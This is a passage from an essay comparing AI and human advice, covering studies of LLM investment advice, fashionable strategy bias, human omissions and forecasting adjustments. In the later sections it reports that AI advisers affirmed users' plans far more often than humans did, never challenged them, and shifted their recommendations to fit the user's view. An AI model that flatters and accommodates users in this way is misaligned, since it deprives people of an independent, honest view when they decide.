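Measuring how much weight a model gives to a fact requires comparing its answers across cases where that fact differs. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) did this by asking four OpenAI models for investment advice for 1,000 invented clients, who differed in age, income, savings, debt, dependants, stated tolerance for risk, investment timeline and other respects. Each model divided every client's money among 20 products, such as savings accounts, bonds and shares.

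Ross and Lo chose the clients so that the facts about them were almost unrelated to each other. For instance, older clients did not have higher incomes than younger ones on average, so an apparent effect of age could not be an effect of income. They then built surrogate models, which are simple statistical models meant to predict the LLM's recommendation from the facts about the client. If a surrogate predicts well, the researchers can see which facts it relies on and infer that the same facts drive the LLM's recommendations.

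For each type of investment, they calculated every fact's share of the surrogate's predictive weight. The shares (s) add up to 1, and squaring them gives a measure of how concentrated the decision is:

concentration = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

Here k is the number of facts. The concentration would be 0.1 if ten facts mattered equally and 1 if only one mattered. For the amount that GPT-4o put into shares, the concentration was 0.78. The surrogate explained 88% of the variation in these amounts between clients.

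The dominant fact was the client's own statement of how much risk they would tolerate. This table gives its share of the predictive weight for the amount invested in shares:

| Model | Without web search | With web search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.1% |

In their summary, Ross and Lo put the share at 57–88% for most models, but in their detailed results it is lower for the two larger GPT-5.4 models. The share also varies by type of investment. When GPT-5.4 decided how much cash a client should hold, the most influential fact, the client's liquid assets, had a share of only 29.8%.

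Relying heavily on one fact can be reasonable. Whether a client was saving for education accounted for 72.5% of the weight in GPT-5.4's use of tax-advantaged accounts, which makes sense because the products on offer included a college savings plan. Risk tolerance is also an obvious basis for deciding how many shares someone should own. Ross and Lo mention an earlier study in which Fieberg and colleagues found the same reliance on risk tolerance and considered it broadly appropriate.

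Ross and Lo reply that an adviser must consider a client's capacity to bear losses as well as willingness to risk them. Someone who calls himself an aggressive investor may have large debts and need the money in three years. People also tend to overstate their tolerance for risk when markets are rising. These are good reasons to give income, debt and timeline more weight. But no human advisers made recommendations for the same 1,000 clients, so the experiment doesn't show whether professionals weigh these facts any better. It also doesn't cover unusual facts like the failed move, because the profiles contained only standard items from a financial questionnaire.

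Web search helped unevenly. The models almost never searched when searching was optional, so Ross and Lo required them to look up interest rates, market performance and economic conditions. The share of risk tolerance then fell from 82.4% to 42.1% for GPT-4o's cash recommendations but rose for GPT-5.4 Mini's stock recommendations.

All four models spread clients' money more widely after searching. However, the three GPT-5.4 models also gave different clients more similar portfolios, perhaps because interest rates and market conditions are the same for everyone. The average overlap between two clients' portfolios rose from 0.36 to 0.43 for GPT-5.4, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical portfolios.

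Meanwhile, GPT-5.4's explanations seemed to become more personal with search. Ross and Lo had two other LLMs compare how relevant the explanations written with and without search were to the client. The LLMs rated them equal in 60% of cases, and in the rest they more often picked those written with search. So a client might read an explanation that discusses her debts and tax position, and have no way of knowing that other clients got much the same portfolio.

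### Fashionable strategies

In March 2026, Angelo Romasanta, Llewellyn Thomas and Natalia Levina reported in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return* that leading LLMs almost always picked the same fashionable business strategies, whatever the company's situation.

The researchers ran 15,000 simulations with seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026). In each simulation, they asked a model to choose between two strategies. The seven choices included whether to compete through distinctive products or low prices, whether to plan for the long or short term, and whether to use technology to assist workers or replace them. The researchers also varied the kind of company, from start-ups to conglomerates, and the wording of the question.

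The models consistently preferred the same side of most choices, favouring distinctive products, long-term planning and assisting workers. The exception was whether to explore new opportunities or exploit existing strengths, where ChatGPT tended to prefer exploring and other models leaned towards exploiting. Asking for pros and cons first often made little difference. Detailed descriptions of the company reduced the biases "only modestly", according to the University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*, a summary of the research.

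The either-or format probably exaggerates how strongly the models hold these preferences. Suppose a model considers long-term planning slightly better for nine companies out of ten. If it must choose one side, it will recommend long-term planning to all nine, and its answers will look just as uniform as those of a model that never considers anything else. A freer format would let it recommend mostly long-term planning to one company and a more even mixture to another.

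But when the models did not have to choose, they often recommended both strategies at once, such as distinctive products and the lowest prices. That advice can be as generic as a fixed preference, and Romasanta and colleagues consider such mixtures risky because they leave a company without clear priorities. The investment experiment didn't use either-or choices either, yet one fact still dominated many of its results. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that models repeatedly ranked AI-related options first when users asked open questions, such as what to study or invest in.

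So the format can't be the whole explanation. It is harder to say how often the fashionable answer is wrong. Distinctive products may suit most of the companies in the simulations, so recommending them consistently would often be correct. The clearest errors would be popular recommendations that the company's situation rules out, such as long-term planning for a firm that will run out of cash next month. The Duisburg-Essen summary reports that models preferred the long term even where short-term measures could be critical for survival, but not how often. Human consultants follow fashions too, but the study did not test any.

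### What newer models and clarifying questions change

Newer models appear to use more of the facts they have. Risk tolerance dominated GPT-5.4's investment advice much less than GPT-4o's. GPT-5.4 was also better at rejecting unworkable plans in Ariel and Laban's scenarios, although a fact that makes a plan impossible is easier to handle than one that merely counts against it. However, GPT-5.4 gave different clients more similar portfolios than GPT-4o did, even without web search (0.36 compared with 0.26).

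Clarifying questions help when a fact is missing, but the benefit so far looks small. Litvak and Liu had another model look up the answers to Claude Sonnet 4's questions in the person's profile, then asked Claude for advice again. With the six-part list, the usefulness of its advice rose from 3.24 to 3.51 on a five-point scale. With the plain prompt, where Claude asked fewer questions, usefulness fell slightly.

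When Claude also had the stored summary, the list made its first answer slightly less useful (3.57 compared with 3.72), because Claude asked questions before giving advice. After Claude received the answers, its response was slightly more useful with the list than without it (3.67 compared with 3.61). Real users might gain less, since they can misremember the answers or get bored with questions, and the lookup never got bored. Litvak and Liu also warn that a company could use the same list to collect more personal information, and recommend that assistants get explicit consent.

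A fact may also have less effect if it comes up late in the conversation. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) cites an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which LLMs did worse when given instructions in pieces over several turns than when given them all at once. If this also applies to advice, the woman with the job offer should let the LLM ask its questions, then start a new conversation with all her answers in a single message.

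Neither memory nor questions will help if the LLM has information about the failed move but doesn't use it. She can test for this with a small version of Ross and Lo's method, giving the same account of her situation in another conversation but saying that the earlier move went well. If the recommendation and the reservations are much the same, the failure probably had little influence on the advice.

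## What do human advisers leave out?

The friend who remembers the failed move may not think to mention it, and may never have heard of repayment terms. Psychologists began measuring what people leave out long before LLMs could give advice. Most of their experiments studied people making their own decisions or experts making predictions, so they are only indirect evidence about a friend's advice.

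### Objectives that people forget

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students what they wanted from a decision and then checked how much they had forgotten. In the first of three experiments, 62 students imagined they had not yet chosen a business school and listed every objective relevant to the choice. They then read a master list of 28 possible objectives, such as "geographic location", and ticked the ones that mattered to them. Finally, they marked which ticked objectives matched something they had already written, and ranked their top ten.

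The second experiment repeated this with 70 other students, who ranked their top ten a week later, when they were less likely to remember which objectives they had thought of on their own. The third experiment involved 28 students who were looking for a summer internship. They had a week to think about their objectives, and the researchers encouraged them to consult other people.

| Decision | Relevant objectives (average) | Missed at first (average) | Share missed |
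| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Business school | 13.6 | 7.6 | 56% |
| Business school, ranked a week later | 14.3 | 7.7 | 54% |
| Summer internship | 14.8 | 7.9 | 53% |

The paper's abstract puts the share of objectives missed at "nearly half", but it was slightly more than half each time. Many of the missed objectives were important. In both business-school experiments, students left out about four of their own top ten. In the second, 35% left out the objective they later ranked first. The internship students rated the importance of the objectives they had forgotten at 6.8 out of 9 on average, compared with 7.4 for those they had listed.

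Ticking objectives on a list is easier than writing them down, and some of the listed objectives overlap, so a student who wrote only "a better CV" could seem to have forgotten about becoming more attractive to employers. However, students could match one of their own objectives to several on the list, and Bond and colleagues thought they did so generously. To check whether the internship students would call anything important, the researchers added an objective that nobody had mentioned, mentoring other employees, to the list they rated, and it scored only 2.9. The exact share of objectives forgotten depends on how finely the master list divides them, but the students clearly forgot things they cared about. The experiments did not test whether this led to worse decisions.

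People who forget an objective can miss side effects. One of the internship objectives was to be in a particular place, such as near family or friends. A student who forgets this when comparing two offers has no reason to notice that one is far from home.

Bond and colleagues suggest asking friends who know the person well, though they did not test this. Their case study of a company gives some reason to doubt that any one adviser would name every relevant objective. In the 1990s, Keeney interviewed 12 executives about what a new software business at Seagate, a disc-drive maker, should achieve. Each interview lasted about an hour and included questions about areas the executive might have neglected. The executives could revise their lists afterwards. Together they named 39 specific objectives, but the average executive named only 14 (36%), and only one named more than half.

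Only one of the 12 managers named an objective concerning society, although Keeney's questions covered it. The managers later agreed that the combined list represented what the company wanted. Unlike the students, they did not each tick the objectives they endorsed, so the 36% is not strictly comparable with the students' results.

Prompts can help people remember more. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) say people omit objectives because they do not think broadly enough about the range of possible objectives, or do not think deeply enough about the part they do consider. In their experiments, people listed more objectives when they saw the names of categories. A challenge to do better also helped if it came with a warning that important objectives were missing. The longer lists were no lower in quality. These prompts resemble the six-part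 list that helped LLMs identify more missing facts, so how someone asks for advice may matter with both human and AI advisers.

### How people weigh the facts they have

In 1954, the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of turning facts about a person into a prediction, in a book called *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical prediction, an expert considers the facts and forms a judgement. In statistical prediction, a fixed formula combines them:

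score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Each x is a fact, such as a student's school grades, and each w is its weight in the formula. Meehl found about 20 studies that had compared formulas with experts on questions such as how well students would do at college or whether prisoners would reoffend. The formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined the results of a much larger set of studies on human health and behaviour. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate than the experts. The formulas did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts did substantially better in only 6–16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

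One reason is that people weigh the same facts differently on different occasions. Suppose a careers adviser rates job offers out of 100. The adviser gives salary, prospects and location the right weights on average, but mood or tiredness moves each rating up or down by 10 points at random. A formula with the adviser's own average weights would have the same knowledge without the random movement. Their errors are then related as follows:

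average squared error of the adviser = average squared error of the formula + 10²

Even a formula that copies the weight an adviser usually gives each factor would beat the adviser. Reviews of this research, including Grove and colleagues' review, consistently find that people are good at collecting information but worse at combining it into a decision.

An adviser can mention every relevant fact and still give one of them too much weight, so inconsistent weighting is a different problem from omission. It suggests that the friend may be more useful for supplying facts than for judging what they add up to. That alone is no reason for the woman to leave the judging to an LLM, which is not a fixed formula and may also answer differently when she rewords her question.

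### The broken leg

Meehl also described a case in which anyone should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula uses a professor's age, academic field and personality to predict a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. Then his doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, because they are too rare to have appeared in the data behind it, but anyone who hears about this one knows that he won't go.

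The failed move that a friend knows about could be a fact of this kind. But people may think they have found a broken leg when they haven't. Some of the best evidence comes from companies that use software to predict sales of each product. Their planners then raise or lower the forecasts to account for information the software lacks, such as a coming promotion.

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. In three of the companies, planners' changes to the forecasts improved accuracy on average. Larger changes tended to help more, while smaller ones often reduced accuracy. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones.

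An earlier version of the study, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, gives the share of changes that were at least in the right direction. Here a "large" change is one above the median size for changes in that direction:

| Change to the forecast | Right direction, three manufacturers | Right direction, one retailer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small increase | 55% | 36% |
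| Large increase | 74% | 61% |
| Small decrease | 63% | 77% |
| Large decrease | 79% | 82% |

When the retailer's planners made small increases to forecasts, they were wrong about the direction more than half the time. A change in the right direction can also be too large. When the manufacturers' planners lowered a forecast, the average error fell from 46.9% of actual sales to 26.6%, but when they raised one, it rose from 29.1% to 39.6%. The median error after an increase fell slightly, from 20.2% to 17.6%, so a minority of overly optimistic increases probably caused most of the rise in average error.

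Fildes and colleagues think that planners make large changes when they have reliable information and small ones when they are hedging. This is plausible, but the researchers inferred reliability from the size of the change without measuring it separately. Some of the improvement may also have come from correcting poor software forecasts. At the retailer, a forecast that repeated the previous week's sales was more accurate than both the software's forecast and the planners' revised version.

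A later analysis is less favourable to the planners. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that planners' changes typically improved accuracy for only just over half of products. They found only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant information the software lacked. Planners seemed instead to respond to cues that were irrelevant or predicted little. Access to the facts of a case is therefore not enough, because people may change a forecast for unrelated reasons.

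For the woman with the job offer, this suggests that her friend's knowledge is most worth adding when it is a definite fact that the LLM lacks and that could substantially change the answer. The failed move is such a fact, but a vague feeling that she would enjoy the new job a little less than the LLM predicts is not. The planners' poor record with increases is also a reason for her to be more careful about facts that favour the outcome she hopes for.

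The planners had to guess how much to adjust the forecast because the software couldn't take in a fact like a promotion. She can instead tell the LLM about the failed move and ask again, although the investment experiment by Ross and Lo shows that a model may give some facts very little weight.

### Whether people notice side effects

People can miss side effects too, even if AI advisers miss them more often. In *The Logic of Failure* (1989), the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner describes an experiment in which 12 people ran Tanaland, an imaginary region of East Africa, for ten simulated years. They could improve medical care, irrigate fields and take many other measures, each with several consequences, some of them delayed. Most of them did well at first, as food supplies rose and fewer people died. The population then grew faster than the food supply, causing famine.

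In a larger experiment, 48 people each acted as mayor of a simulated town called Lohhausen, also for ten simulated years. Some did much better than others. The successful mayors were more likely to test their assumptions and to consider how a measure would affect other parts of the town.

These experiments have limits as evidence about advice. The participants were running unfamiliar places, and the consequences of their decisions depended on equations the researchers had written. Some of the connections would have been hard for anyone to guess. But it takes no special knowledge of Tanaland to see that its population might grow if fewer people die, and most participants still failed to plan for it.

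People also miss effects that arise only from a combination of decisions. Researchers call the habit of considering each decision separately narrow framing or narrow bracketing. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in 1981 with a pair of gambles. In 2009, Rabin and Weizsäcker, in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, repeated the experiment with slightly different amounts. Participants saw two decisions on the same sheet and knew that both would count:

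- **First decision:** (A) gain £2.40 for certain, or (B) have a 25% chance of gaining £10.
- **Second decision:** (C) lose £7.50 for certain, or (D) have a 75% chance of losing £10.

People tend to like certain gains and to gamble in order to avoid losses, which makes A and D attractive. But the combined results show that this is a mistake:

| Choices | With 25% probability | With 75% probability |
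| --- | --- | --- |
| A and D | gain £2.40 | lose £7.60 |
| B and C | gain £2.50 | lose £7.50 |

B and C have the same odds as A and D and pay 10p more either way, yet 28% of participants chose A and D when playing for real money. With imaginary stakes 100 times as large, about 60% did. When Rabin and Weizsäcker showed people the four possible combinations instead of two separate decisions, the share fell to 0% in the laboratory and 6% in a survey of the American public. But in another set of gambles, 29% of people still chose badly after seeing the combinations.

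How often people make this mistake varies. In the original experiment, 60% of participants chose A and D with small real stakes, more than twice the share in the repeat. But people also tended to consider decisions separately in experiments with a different design. In *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, Ellis and Freeman (2024) tested whether people's choices were consistent with considering all their decisions together, and rejected this for 85–100% of participants.

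The woman with the job offer could make a similar mistake if she treats accepting the job, selling her flat and abandoning her degree as separate decisions. Each may look sensible alone, but together they could leave her with no easy way back if the job goes badly. An adviser could help her consider them together. However, the gambles affected only the person choosing, so they are not evidence about whether people overlook harm to others.

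Neither Dörner nor Rabin and Weizsäcker gave the same tasks to an AI, so their experiments can't show which kind of adviser misses more side effects. They do show that we can't rely on human advisers to catch side effects. The friend may well be the one who mentions the hospital trips, but perhaps only because the friend knows more facts about the case, including about the father.

### Which specifics people miss

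The claim that human advisers miss specifics is weakest for the facts of the case, at least when the adviser knows the person well. But people don't always mention what they know. The business students left out about half of their own wishes, which they knew better than anyone, so a friend could easily forget to bring up the failed move.

The idea is more plausible for technical detail, although the evidence is less direct. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start. When the researchers removed several major causes, people, including experienced mechanics, greatly underestimated how much was missing. In *Beyond Words*, experts produced a comprehensive risk analysis in far fewer scenarios than the LLMs did, which also suggests that expertise does not prevent omissions.

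Experts and lay advisers probably leave out different things. An employment lawyer would probably spot the repayment clause in the woman's contract but may never hear about her father. Her friend knows all about him but might not know that such clauses exist. A stranger on an internet forum may know about neither. The result of comparing humans with AI could therefore depend on which humans the researchers recruited.

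Advising someone else also differs from deciding for oneself. Bond's students and the people who chose between gambles were deciding for themselves, and the experts in Grove's studies were making predictions about others, so none of them was advising a friend. An adviser with no stake in the outcome might avoid some of the wishful thinking that the sales planners seemed to show, but has to guess what the other person cares about.

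That may matter less than it seems, because the students could pick out the objectives they had forgotten as soon as they saw them. An adviser may only need to mention a possibility for the woman to realise it matters to her. This works less well for technical details, since she may not know whether a repayment clause is important until someone explains what it would cost her.

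## How does human and AI advice on the same decision differ?

Most studies that give people and AIs the same decision concern companies and public policy, where researchers can compare an AI's answers with those experts have already worked out.

### Considerations the AI's lists left out

Simon and Siebert (2025), in *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, took six decisions for which specialists had published a list of objectives in the journal *Decision Analysis*. They asked GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, to list objectives for the same decisions, once with a simple request and once with a detailed explanation of what makes a good list. They scored the AI's lists from 1 to 7 on nine properties, and at least one author from each original paper reviewed the scores.

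The AI's individual objectives scored well, with medians of 6.25 for being understandable and 5 for being measurable. Its lists as a whole scored much lower, with medians of 2.75 for completeness and 2 for conciseness. Nearly all the lists contained 20 objectives, and many of these mattered only as a means to another. For example, a self-driving car's response time matters because it affects safety.

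| Decision | Completeness, simple request | Completeness, detailed request | What the AI left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evacuating large buildings | 1.5 | 1.5 | Risks to responders, effects on friends and relatives, property operations |
| Assessing junior soldiers | 2.5 | 3.5 | Motivation, resilience, confidence, self-esteem and work ethic (simple request) |
| Military energy use | 6 | 5.5 | Little |
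| Cybersecurity | 1.5 | 3 | Most of the harm an attack does, apart from one catch-all objective (simple request) |
| Self-driving vehicles | 2 | 2 | Speed and comfort |
| Early drug development | 5 | 5 | Economic cost to society |

Some of these omissions fit the claim that AI overlooks side effects. Danger to the firefighters who go in is a side effect of getting people out of a building, and the cost to society is a side effect of a company's choice of drugs. But the AI also left out the speed and comfort of self-driving vehicles, which are central considerations because they are a large part of what passengers want.

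The detailed request barely helped, raising 15 of the 54 scores and lowering six. For two decisions, Simon and Siebert also gave the AI a set of techniques for thinking of objectives and a critique of its first attempt. With both, its lists shrank to six objectives and became much less repetitive, but completeness rose only from 3 to 4 for cybersecurity and fell from 5 to 4.5 for drug development.

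This comparison can only catch the AI's omissions, because it scores the AI's lists against the experts' lists. For example, the AI's lists for energy and cybersecurity included scalability, which the experts' lists did not, but the scoring could not count this as an expert omission. The judges were not neutral, since Simon had helped to write the expert list for energy and Siebert the one for drug development. However, they don't seem to have favoured their own work, because the AI got its highest completeness scores on those two. Simon and Siebert suggest that the AI did well on energy because the experts had drawn their objectives from public documents.

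They tried some of the requests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-2 and got broadly similar results, but all three models are now old. The human standard was also unusually high. Ralph Keeney, who wrote the original paper on evacuations, told them that both of the AI's lists were "better than most individuals could create". That is one expert's opinion, but it fits the experiments in which students forgot roughly half of their own objectives. Even if an AI's list is a poor substitute for professional analysis, it could still remind the woman with the job offer of several things she had forgotten.

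### Executive decisions

Newer models also fell short of experts in a test of business advice. Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026), in *EuroExec*, recruited 47 experts, who wrote 413 problems based on cases from their own careers in European business. Each problem came with a checklist of five to ten things a good answer should include. Two experts graded every answer without knowing which model wrote it. An answer "solved" the problem if it met at least 60% of the checklist and averaged at least 3 out of 5 for general quality.

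For 33 of the problems, the experts who had set them also wrote an ideal answer, and other experts graded it blind alongside the AIs' answers. These are the results for those 33:

| Adviser | Solved | Checklist met | General quality (of 5) | Ranked first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human expert | 92.4% | 94.9% | 4.33 | 74.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 39.4% | 54.8% | 4.04 | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 33.3% | 51.0% | 3.80 | 6.1% |
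| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.2% | 45.3% | 3.50 | 4.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.2% | 46.6% | 3.62 | 3.0% |
| Mistral Large | 13.6% | 36.9% | 3.05 | 1.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 12.1% | 37.8% | 3.16 | 1.5% |

The paper mainly compares the experts' 92.4% solve rate on 33 problems with Fable 5's 56.9% on all 413. The gap is even wider when both are measured on the same 33 problems.

But the test strongly favoured the experts. The people who wrote the human answers had also written the checklists, so they knew what the graders would look for. Each problem also had to be rewritten, about 30 times, until a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60% of its checklist on average. The resulting checklists will tend to contain things that LLMs leave out.

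Fable 5 came fairly close to the experts on general quality scores, which don't depend directly on the checklist. The graders still ranked the expert's answer first about three times out of four. This is better evidence of a real advantage, although the same graders also marked the checklist, which may have influenced their rankings.

One published example shows an AI missing a side effect. The head of a German grocery chain asks for a one-page memo recommending one of three ways to raise profits. The AI recommends the option that spends most of the money on automation, online ordering and better store formats in Germany. Its memo compares debt, margins and revenue at length but never mentions that automation might eliminate jobs. The checklist included job losses and the damage they could do to the company's reputation and political standing.

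The answer also lacked technical details that the checklist required, such as an investment breakdown for each of the five years. The two graders gave it 2 and 1.5 out of 8, though one page may not have room for everything on the checklist. Arnal and colleagues did not sort the models' failures by type, so their results can't show whether the models were especially likely to miss side effects or left out a bit of everything.

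### Detailed plans and what they would cost

The result closest to the two-part claim comes from *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* (Ke, Zhou and Zhao, 2025). The researchers chose ten papers on social security from a leading Chinese journal and removed the policy recommendations. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, each read the rest of every paper and wrote new recommendations. Three experts then ranked the original recommendations and the two models' versions without knowing who had written which.

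DeepSeek came first on nine of the ten papers and the human researchers on one. GPT-4o came last on nine. In their written comments, the experts tended to credit DeepSeek with more concrete measures, clearer numerical targets and better coordination between government departments. They more often credited the researchers with controlling costs and risks and proposing measures that officials could carry out.

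The two papers that Ke and colleagues describe in full complicate the impression, from a quick reading, that the AI had the technical detail and the people noticed the consequences.

In one case, DeepSeek and researchers both proposed changes to social insurance for delivery riders and couriers. DeepSeek's proposals included letting workers who earn less than 60% of the local average wage pay pension contributions on a reduced base, and fining companies that evade contributions two to three times the amount owed. It also suggested rewards for people who stay insured, self-service terminals at delivery depots and a timetable, none of which the researchers mentioned. The researchers proposed changes to outpatient insurance and to the minimum number of years of pension contributions, which DeepSeek left out.

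The researchers also said nothing about whether their plan was feasible, while DeepSeek predicted that the costs would be manageable and the opposition small. If the experts were right to worry about cost and resistance, DeepSeek underestimated these problems rather than omitting them.

The other paper was about families who care for disabled elderly people. The researchers wanted policy to be designed around the whole family, with paid leave for carers and help that starts before a crisis. GPT-4o suggested training and temporary relief for carers but left out paid leave. It also called for more care workers without addressing a national shortage of about three million. But it proposed making it easier for families to qualify for disability subsidies, which the researchers didn't mention.

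GPT-4o's recommendations were also vaguer than the researchers', so DeepSeek's advantage in detail doesn't extend to AI in general. The format may have affected the ranking too. Ke and colleagues had DeepSeek turn the researchers' paragraphs into bullet points to hide who had written what. Other people checked that the bullet points kept the meaning, but a list can still lose some of the reasoning that made a recommendation persuasive.

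### Different priorities

Advisers can also disagree about which considerations matter most. *What Would an LLM Do?* (Le Coz, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with scenarios in which a charity must choose between four policies on homelessness. Two experts each from Barcelona, Johannesburg and South Bend, Indiana, ranked the policies in ten scenarios about their own city. GPT-4.1 ranked them too.

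| City | GPT-4.1 and an expert chose the same policy | The two experts chose the same policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Barcelona | 50% | 50% |
| Johannesburg | 55% | 50% |
| South Bend | 50% | 20% |

GPT-4.1 therefore agreed with the experts at least as often as the experts agreed with each other. These percentages are rough because there were only ten scenarios per city, but they are a reason not to treat "the human view" as a single thing.

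When GPT-4.1 and the experts did differ, the experts more often chose policies that build skills or social ties, and GPT-4.1 more often chose policies that protect people from immediate physical danger. In a South Bend scenario about people living in their vehicles, the expert preferred grants to help them move into stable rooms, while GPT-4.1 preferred a supervised car park. Every adviser chose from the same four options, so this is a difference in priorities, and we can't tell from it what either would have left out.

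Le Coz and colleagues then simulated the effects of each side's choices in Barcelona, using three scenarios in which GPT-4.1 and the expert had disagreed. DeepSeek-R1 translated each policy into changes in the behaviour of 80 simulated people. The researchers ran the simulation ten times over two simulated months and compared the results with ten runs without the policy. The table shows how far each policy changed the average satisfaction of homeless people's needs:

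| Scenario | Who chose the policy | Physical needs | Safety | Belonging | Self-esteem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | GPT-4.1 | +0.019 | +0.032 | +0.021 | +0.037 |
| 1 | Expert | −0.004 | +0.026 | −0.036 | +0.027 |
| 3 | GPT-4.1 | +0.012 | +0.031 | +0.012 | +0.036 |
| 3 | Expert | +0.011 | +0.030 | +0.009 | +0.035 |
| 5 | GPT-4.1 | +0.014 | +0.031 | +0.014 | +0.038 |
| 5 | Expert | +0.002 | +0.029 | −0.016 | +0.033 |

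GPT-4.1's choices did better on every measure, though the differences in scenario 3 were tiny. But the researchers compared each policy only with having no policy, not with the other side's choice.

The experts generally favoured policies that strengthen social ties, yet in the simulation their choices made belonging worse in two of the three scenarios. They may have been mistaken, but it seems at least as likely that the simulation failed to capture the effects they expected, because an LLM decided how each policy would change people's behaviour. The simulation also covered only two months, which is too short for the benefits of policies such as job training to appear. The simulation is therefore weak evidence that the AI's choices were better.

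Le Coz and colleagues conclude that LLMs are less sensitive than experts to local circumstances. In other studies, AIs have responded more than people to a fact about the case. Hosseini and colleagues tested models on kidney allocation and, in one version, varied whether the patients had particular knowledge, could have obtained it, or had no access to it. People's average ratings changed little, by at most 0.61 points on a seven-point scale, but the models' decisions changed considerably. The models passed over one of the patients in 24.2% of trials when that patient had the knowledge and in 7.5% when the patient could not have obtained it. People therefore don't always respond more to details than AIs do, though it is hard to call either response an error.

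### Convincing advice and better decisions

In all of these studies, experts or simulations judged the advice, and nobody had to act on it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured what people did after receiving advice. Each participant entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize to give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Before deciding, some discussed the choice in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it in a live text chat with another participant, and the rest had no discussion. Each group had about 140 people, not counting the participants who acted as advisers.

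| | AI adviser | Human adviser | No adviser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words from the adviser | 525 | 65 | n/a |
| Rated rational (of 7) | 5.82 | 4.45 | n/a |
| Rated trustworthy (of 7) | 5.64 | 4.35 | n/a |
| Adviser affirmed the participant's plan | 87% | 47% | n/a |
| Adviser suggested an amount | 64% | 33% | n/a |
| Average amount suggested | £36.70 | £35.90 | n/a |
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |

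The AI shared facts about the charity more often, and the odds that it gave reasons for a recommendation were about ten times as high. Participants found its advice more convincing, yet donations did not differ significantly between the three groups. The amount participants planned to give before the chat largely predicted the amount they gave afterwards.

The experiment shows that people can rate advice as much more rational and convincing without acting any differently, though it is too small to rule out an effect of a few pounds. It can't show which group decided best, because there is no correct amount to give to charity. We should be equally careful with results like those in *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), where raters preferred AI advice on well-being to advice from Reddit. Maier and colleagues also cite Luettgau and colleagues, who found that people readily follow personal advice from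 AI but that it doesn't improve their well-being.

The amounts the advisers suggested help to explain why the AI had so little effect. When the researchers put the decision to the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it suggested giving much less, on average almost exactly the same amount as the human advisers. Maier and colleagues think it accommodated the user's perspective. If so, the conversation removed much of the difference of opinion that could have made the AI useful as a second adviser. The woman with the job offer might get a more independent view by asking the LLM for its opinion before she reveals her own.

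The experiment also fills a gap in the evidence on flattery, since Cheng and colleagues had compared AIs mainly with Reddit users. Here the human advisers were ordinary participants, and the AI still affirmed the other person's plan far more often. But even the human advisers openly challenged the plan in only 3% of chats, and the AIs never did.

These human advisers were strangers who wrote about 65 words each, so they are a poor stand-in for an old friend. Only 64% of the people they advised believed they were talking to a human. Maier and colleagues found the same donation results when they looked only at those who did.

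### Doing nothing, and saying no

Some human biases are stronger in AI advice. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared how 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) responded to 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people in the nine dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water during a drought. In the other 13, which were moral dilemmas such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, the models recommended doing nothing more often than people did, even when acting would have helped more people.

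Psychologists call this preference for inaction omission bias. People have it too, but in these dilemmas it was stronger in the models.

The models also tended to answer "no", whatever the question. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that rewording a question could therefore reverse a model's recommendation, and that the same happened with everyday conflicts from r/AmITheAsshole. When the researchers asked about each action and its opposite, people's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points on average between the two versions, while the gap for the models ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points, according to 404 Media.

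Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that even changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral choices.

Training LLMs to be chatbots may cause these biases. Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained to be a chatbot had both biases, but the raw model and a version trained on data from psychology experiments did not. All of these models date from 2024, so current ones may behave differently. The woman with the job offer can check by asking "Should I take the job?" in one conversation and "Should I turn it down?" in another. If the LLM answers "no" both times, its answers show a bias and are of little use in deciding about the job.

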